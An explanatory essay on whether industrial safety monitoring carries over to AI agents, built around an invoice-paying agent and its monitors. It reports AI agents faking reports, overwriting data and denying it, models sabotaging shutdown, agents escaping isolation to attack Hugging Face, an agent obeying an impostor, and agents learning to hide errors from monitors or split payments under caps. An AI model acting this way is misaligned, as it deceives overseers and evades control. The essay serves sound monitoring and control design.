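Later the company adds a rule to its ledger, the accounting system that passes payments to the bank. A payment goes through only if the receiving bank account is on a list of approved suppliers and the amount is no more than $10,000. The purchasing department keeps the list, and the agent can't edit it.

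| What goes wrong | Model reading the explanation | Ledger rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads $4,200 as $42,000 | Misses it, because the explanation has the wrong figure too | Catches it |
| A forged letter changes a supplier's bank account | Probably misses it, because the explanation says the supplier has changed banks | Catches it |
| The agent can't find the order, mentions this, and pays $6,000 anyway | Catches it | Misses it |
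| The agent pays a $4,200 invoice twice and describes each payment as new | Misses it | Misses it |
| An approved supplier bills $8,000 for goods it never delivered | Misses it | Misses it |

The company should keep both monitors, since each catches something the other misses. The table doesn't show that the rule also blocks every genuine invoice above $10,000, which a person then has to approve by hand. If there are many, that person may start approving them without looking.

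### Can anything measure the danger?

An exposed radioactive source gives off gamma rays regardless of what the radiographer thinks, so an alarm can detect the danger directly. Some dangers from AI agents are just as easy to detect. For example, a sealed sandbox should have no internet connections, so any connection is a sign of trouble. In September, OpenAI's monitors flagged such a connection within 15 minutes.

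Other dangers leave nothing to measure. The safety research that GPT-6 Astra quietly left undone, for example, didn't appear in any log.

The invoice agent poses both kinds of danger. A rule can check the account and the amount because they are in the ledger. The most important fact, whether the company owes the money, isn't in the ledger, so someone has to ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived.

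### Relying on the agent's own account

In one case from the IAEA's collection, alarms at a construction base went off when two radiographers drove in with a source in their van. If a guard had asked the men where the source was, they would have said it was in its camera. The alarms worked because they detected radiation directly and didn't depend on the men's answer.

A monitor that has to question the agent is in a weak position when the agent has something to hide. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case study in which AI agents doing financial work and facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when questioned. The reports showed a healthy business, and a monitor who checked the data would have found only what the agents had left there. A monitor therefore needs to check records that the agent can't change, rather than rely on the agent's explanations.

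Even a truthful transcript can leave out the cause of a decision. When software cancels part of an agent's work, it may delete the text from the conversation but leave traces of it in the memory of the server that runs the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 63 cases in which these traces changed a protected decision 25 times, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request sent to the model. A monitor that read only the request could not have explained those decisions.

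The ledger rule avoids these problems by reading the payment instruction that the bank will act on, so a false explanation can't affect the check. This only works if the rule reads the same instruction that the bank receives, which is easy to get wrong. If the rule checked a summary of the payment and the agent then sent the instruction separately, the two could differ.

### Operators that adapt to the monitor

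Fitting a high-level switch to a solvent tank doesn't change how the tank's ordinary controls behave. Perez notes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can figure out how a stop mechanism works and act to defeat it.

He cites experiments, covering more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish a task. They did so even when researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when this instruction was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages.

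Such experiments show what models can do under pressure, but they do not measure how often models do it at work. In a test built from realistic, harmless situations, the rate of misbehaviour was about 16 percent for misbehaviour linked to avoiding shutdown and 26 percent for that linked to minimizing effort, which is closer to what OpenAI saw with Astra.

The invoice agent could defeat part of the ledger rule without trying to evade it. Given a $30,000 invoice and a $10,000 cap, it might send four payments of $7,500 because that gets the invoice paid. If the company added a daily limit for each supplier, the agent might spread the payments over a week. The list of approved accounts is harder to get around, because splitting a payment doesn't add an account to the list. A company can therefore expect some checks to last longer than others against the same agent.

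Many failures involve no adaptation to the monitor. An agent may drift away from its task through a series of small steps that each seem reasonable. In one study cited by Perez, a simple monitor detected about 95 percent of the resulting violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. The usual assumption in industrial monitoring, that the operator isn't working against the monitor, is reasonable for such an agent.

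### People evade monitors too

Human operators have not always cooperated either. NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees* lists a $4,000 penalty from 1997 against Barnett Industrial X-Ray in Oklahoma. A radiographer and an assistant had deliberately not worn their alarm ratemeters and other monitoring devices, and had wilfully skipped the survey.

At Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a subcontractor had nine workers cover their dosimeters with lead to lower the readings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan investigates alleged cover-up at nuclear plant*. Authorities suspected the aim was to keep people on the job longer. The lead hid up to 30 percent of the dose. *Lead shields masked radiation readings up to 30%* reports that two companies later corrected the records of five workers.

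These cases rule out the simplest version of the doubters' argument, that monitors worked in industry because people didn't resist them. But the comparison with AI agents fails in some respects.

AI agents differ from human workers in degree, being faster and more numerous. Someone had to cut and fit a lead plate for each dosimeter at Fukushima. In OpenAI's July break-out, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Copies of one model are also likely to find the same loophole, so a workaround that one copy discovers may work for all of them.

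One difference in kind is that a radiographer who takes off an alarm removes their own protection. Most workers therefore have a reason to want the alarm to work, even if an employer or a deadline sometimes gives them a stronger reason to remove it. The invoice agent loses nothing when money goes to a thief, and the law can't deter it. After Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, US courts sent two of its employees to prison, for 40 and 84 months. Perez points out that the cars had not devised the scheme. An agent, however, might cheat without anyone having decided that it should.

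The other difference in kind is that an AI developer can directly change a model's habits through training, whereas a company can't do this to a radiographer. Training may make the model more honest, or it may accidentally teach it to conceal things. Developers can also run the same model through thousands of tests and read its reasoning, which no radiography company could do with its staff. So agents are easier to monitor than people in some ways.

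### Failing for different reasons

The Therac-20's circuits worked as a backstop because the software bug didn't affect them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the safeguards for AI models also fail independently of one another.

In their example, ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same conditions.

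Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making models safe through training or design, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of their weaknesses. They left monitors out of the comparison, but they think monitors and other safeguards outside the model are promising additions because such safeguards differ so much from the seven methods.

Whether a monitor is independent of the agent it checks depends on what it reads. Suppose an agent receives a forged letter about a supplier's bank account and treats it as genuine. A second model that reads only the agent's explanation, which is based on the letter, is unlikely to flag anything. Giving the second model the letter might help, but a forgery good enough to fool one model has a fair chance of fooling another. A rule that checks the ledger isn't affected because it never uses the letter.

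The rule can stop being an independent check even if nobody edits it, because it relies on a list that the forged letter might also cause someone to change. Suppose the purchasing department gets tired of updating the list and gives the agent permission to do it. The letter would then lead the agent to change the list first and then make a payment that passes the rule. The same payment would pass if a clerk believed the letter and updated the list.

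### Is there time to act?

A high-level switch on a solvent tank is set low enough for the valve to close before the liquid reaches the top. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) likewise requires that people or programs be able to detect and stop an AI system's dangerous action faster than the system can carry it out.

The invoice agent normally pays 1,000 invoices a month, but suppose that nothing prevents it from sending 200 payments an hour. The most it could lose before somebody stops it is

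loss = payments per hour × hours until the stop × cap on each payment

With a $10,000 cap and a half-hour delay, the loss could reach 200 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $1 million. A cap that looks cautious for one payment gives little protection when a hundred can go out during the delay. Halving the delay would reduce the loss as much as halving the cap.

Half an hour is a realistic delay between an alert and a pause. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This would be quick enough for an attack that develops over a day, as the one on Hugging Face did, but far too slow for a case like Knight Capital, which lost about $10 million a minute and would have lost roughly $300 million in half an hour.

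Under OpenAI's procedure, staff need a reason to let the agent continue rather than a reason to stop it. This is an advantage because people are often reluctant to stop an operation even when the rules require it. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to break off all of them.

A company running an AI agent can often delay the agent's actions long enough for a monitor to check them. If the ledger holds all payments until five o'clock, a monitor that takes half an hour is fast enough, and suppliers hardly notice the wait. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding an agent's outside actions for validation before they took effect reduced irreversible mistakes. Designers of industrial systems seldom have this option, because they can't delay a physical hazard such as gamma radiation.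 Holding actions also wouldn't suit an agent that trades shares, because the price would move during the wait.

Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI and found no working stop in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but missing, agents and physical machines usually lacked the technical means, while for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, somebody could often have intervened but lacked clear authority. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents. Their agreement supports these results less strongly than agreement between two unrelated people would, because models tend to share errors.

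### Is stopping an agent always safe?

Turning an agent off is often, but not always, the cautious choice, so the phrase "kill switch" can mislead. An agent that summarizes documents can stop mid-sentence without hurting anyone. But cutting the power to a chemical reactor can cause the release that engineers were trying to prevent, so they shut it down in a fixed order. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop that brings them to "a safe state", and Perez complains that the Act doesn't specify what counts as one.

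On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at once in Wuhan, China. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). There were some collisions but no reported injuries (Tech Brew, 2026, *The day the robotaxis froze*). When that many taxis stop together, they can block roads that ambulances need, which is more serious than the nuisance of a single stopped taxi.

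In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's taxis blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and that the rush of requests created a backlog. The human check, which works well for one car at a time, helped cause the jam.

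Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car should not count as having reached a safe state if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. He also suggests that clearing a jam of paused cars may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

Stopping the invoice agent can do harm too. Suppose a manager halts it after the bank accepts a $4,200 transfer but before the agent records it in the ledger. The ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays the supplier again when it restarts. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would make this more likely, because it would erase the agent's own record of the first payment.

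*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore holds that, in a proper rollback, the software must return the agent to an earlier state and also reverse, where possible, whatever the agent has already done to the outside world. Here, that reversal would mean asking the supplier to return the money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs.

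A simpler solution is to design the task so that the agent can stop safely. If the ledger gives each invoice a number and rejects a second payment with the same number, a restart can't cause a double payment. The same rule would catch the repeated $4,200 invoice that both monitors missed. A manager could also let the agent finish and record its current payment before it stops, and reserve immediate stops for emergencies.

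The company also has to decide who may stop the agent. In a case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop that anyone can use is right for an escalator, where the danger is obvious to everyone nearby, but thieves could exploit one on an agent with access to a bank account.

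### Tests that resemble the real thing

Staff at permanent radiography rooms test the warning light and alarm each day with a radiation source. The test is realistic because a source emits the same gamma rays whether someone exposes it on purpose or by mistake.

A test of an agent may not closely resemble real work, because the agent may recognize the test and behave differently. Barrett and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for not showing that Gemini had made a real effort in its safety tests. They considered Gemini's poor results moderately good evidence that it lacked the specific skills tested, but only weak evidence that it would lack similar skills in real use.

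AI monitors can also give different results on the same input. Axios reports that Anthropic tested a monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. A company that ran the test only once could have recorded any of those 12 as either caught or missed.

The ledger rule is much easier to test. An employee can try to send $10,001 to an approved supplier and $10 to an unlisted account, and both payments should fail. The agent isn't involved, so it can't notice the test and change its behavior. These tests show that the rule works as written, but not that it is enough, since it would still allow a duplicate payment to an approved supplier if each payment were within the limit.

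Testing the model that reads explanations takes more effort. The company needs examples of wrong payments, each with the kind of explanation its agent would write. If employees make up the examples, the mistakes may be too obvious. Real errors that suppliers or auditors have found would be better, but a new system won't have many.

### When the monitor's verdicts train the agent

The Therac-20's fuses blew for years without changing its software, so the circuits that caught its bug one week could catch the same bug the next. If AI companies use a monitor's verdicts to train the model it monitors, the model's faults can change so that the monitor no longer catches them.

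Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 wrong payments a month, and its explanations reveal the problem in 12 of them. The second model flags all 12. The company then trains the agent to produce fewer flagged payments. The agent learns to handle the invoice correctly in six of the 12 cases, and to leave the problem out of its explanation in the other six.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
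| Wrong payments | 20 | 14 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 12 | 0 |
| Share of wrong payments missed | 40% | 100% |

The agent makes 30 percent fewer mistakes, but the monitor no longer catches any of those that remain, so the problem appears from its figures to have gone away. When Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, the effect was similar, but it did not appear in the run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning.

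*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends keeping monitoring tools and their training data independent of the system they check. If that independence breaks down, the company should set the affected tools aside and review the decisions that relied on them. This is sound, but an agent that is never trained on its known mistakes will keep making them. One compromise is to train the agent on errors found in other ways, such as through supplier complaints, and use the monitor's findings only for measurement.

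Such training could also weaken the ledger rule, though not as much. If the company penalized the agent for every blocked payment, the agent could avoid the penalty by splitting large invoices.

### Does the monitor need a different employer?

Both invoice monitors belong to the company that runs the agent. If the finance director has promised savings from it, everyone in the department may be reluctant to report the agent's mistakes.

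AI developers have the same conflict of interest on a larger scale. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify what the leading developers say about safety and security. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including training processes, records of decisions and the models' internal workings. They would examine the whole company, not only its products, because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's July break-out, for example, happened in an internal test.

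The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced models, and say the companies closest to the cutting edge should aim for the second level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at the third or fourth level.

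The proposal aims to keep auditors independent by having them disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would check the auditors, as one already does for the auditors of American public companies. The hardest problem is that auditors who depend on fees from the companies they judge have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if companies adopted the plan.

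Barrett and colleagues' review gives some idea of what outsiders can do with little access. Six people working about a day a week for three months found serious gaps in Google DeepMind's published argument, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used that argument when deciding to release the model. Reviewers need access to internal records to answer a question like that, however independent they are.

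An audit also can't replace a monitor, because it is too slow to stop a payment or a break-out. It is more like the yearly test of a radiographer's alarm. An auditor who had asked OpenAI in June which activities its monitors covered might have found that the monitors were off during hacking tests. That answer could soon have been out of date, since developers often change their systems. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, with automatic monitoring between the main reviews.

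For the invoice company, an outside auditor could call the warehouse about the missing goods and ask suppliers whether they had been paid twice. These checks would reveal both errors that the two monitors missed, but only after the company had paid. If the auditor instead used the same kind of model to read the same explanations, it would make the same mistakes as the monitors.

### The seven conditions

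A company deciding whether to rely on a monitor can check each of these conditions separately.

| Condition | Holds in industry | Fails for an agent | Holds for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor can measure the danger directly | Gamma rays from an exposed source | Research that Astra left undone | A connection out of a sealed sandbox |
| The monitor doesn't depend on the operator's account | Alarms at the construction base | Faked reports and overwritten data | A rule that reads the payment instruction |
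| The operator doesn't adapt to the monitor | Ordinary controls on a solvent tank | Models that sabotage a shutdown | An agent that drifts off its task |
| The operator and monitor fail for different reasons | The Therac-20's separate circuits | Two models misled by one forged letter | A supplier list that the agent can't edit |
| There is time to act and a safe state | Closing the inlet of a tank | 200 payments an hour with a half-hour delay | Payments held until five o'clock |
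| Tests can resemble real demands | Daily tests with a radiation source | A model that recognizes the test | A trial payment of $10,001 |
| The monitor's signal doesn't train the operator | Fuses that left the software unchanged | Google's penalty on written reasoning | Google's run that kept the penalty away from the reasoning |
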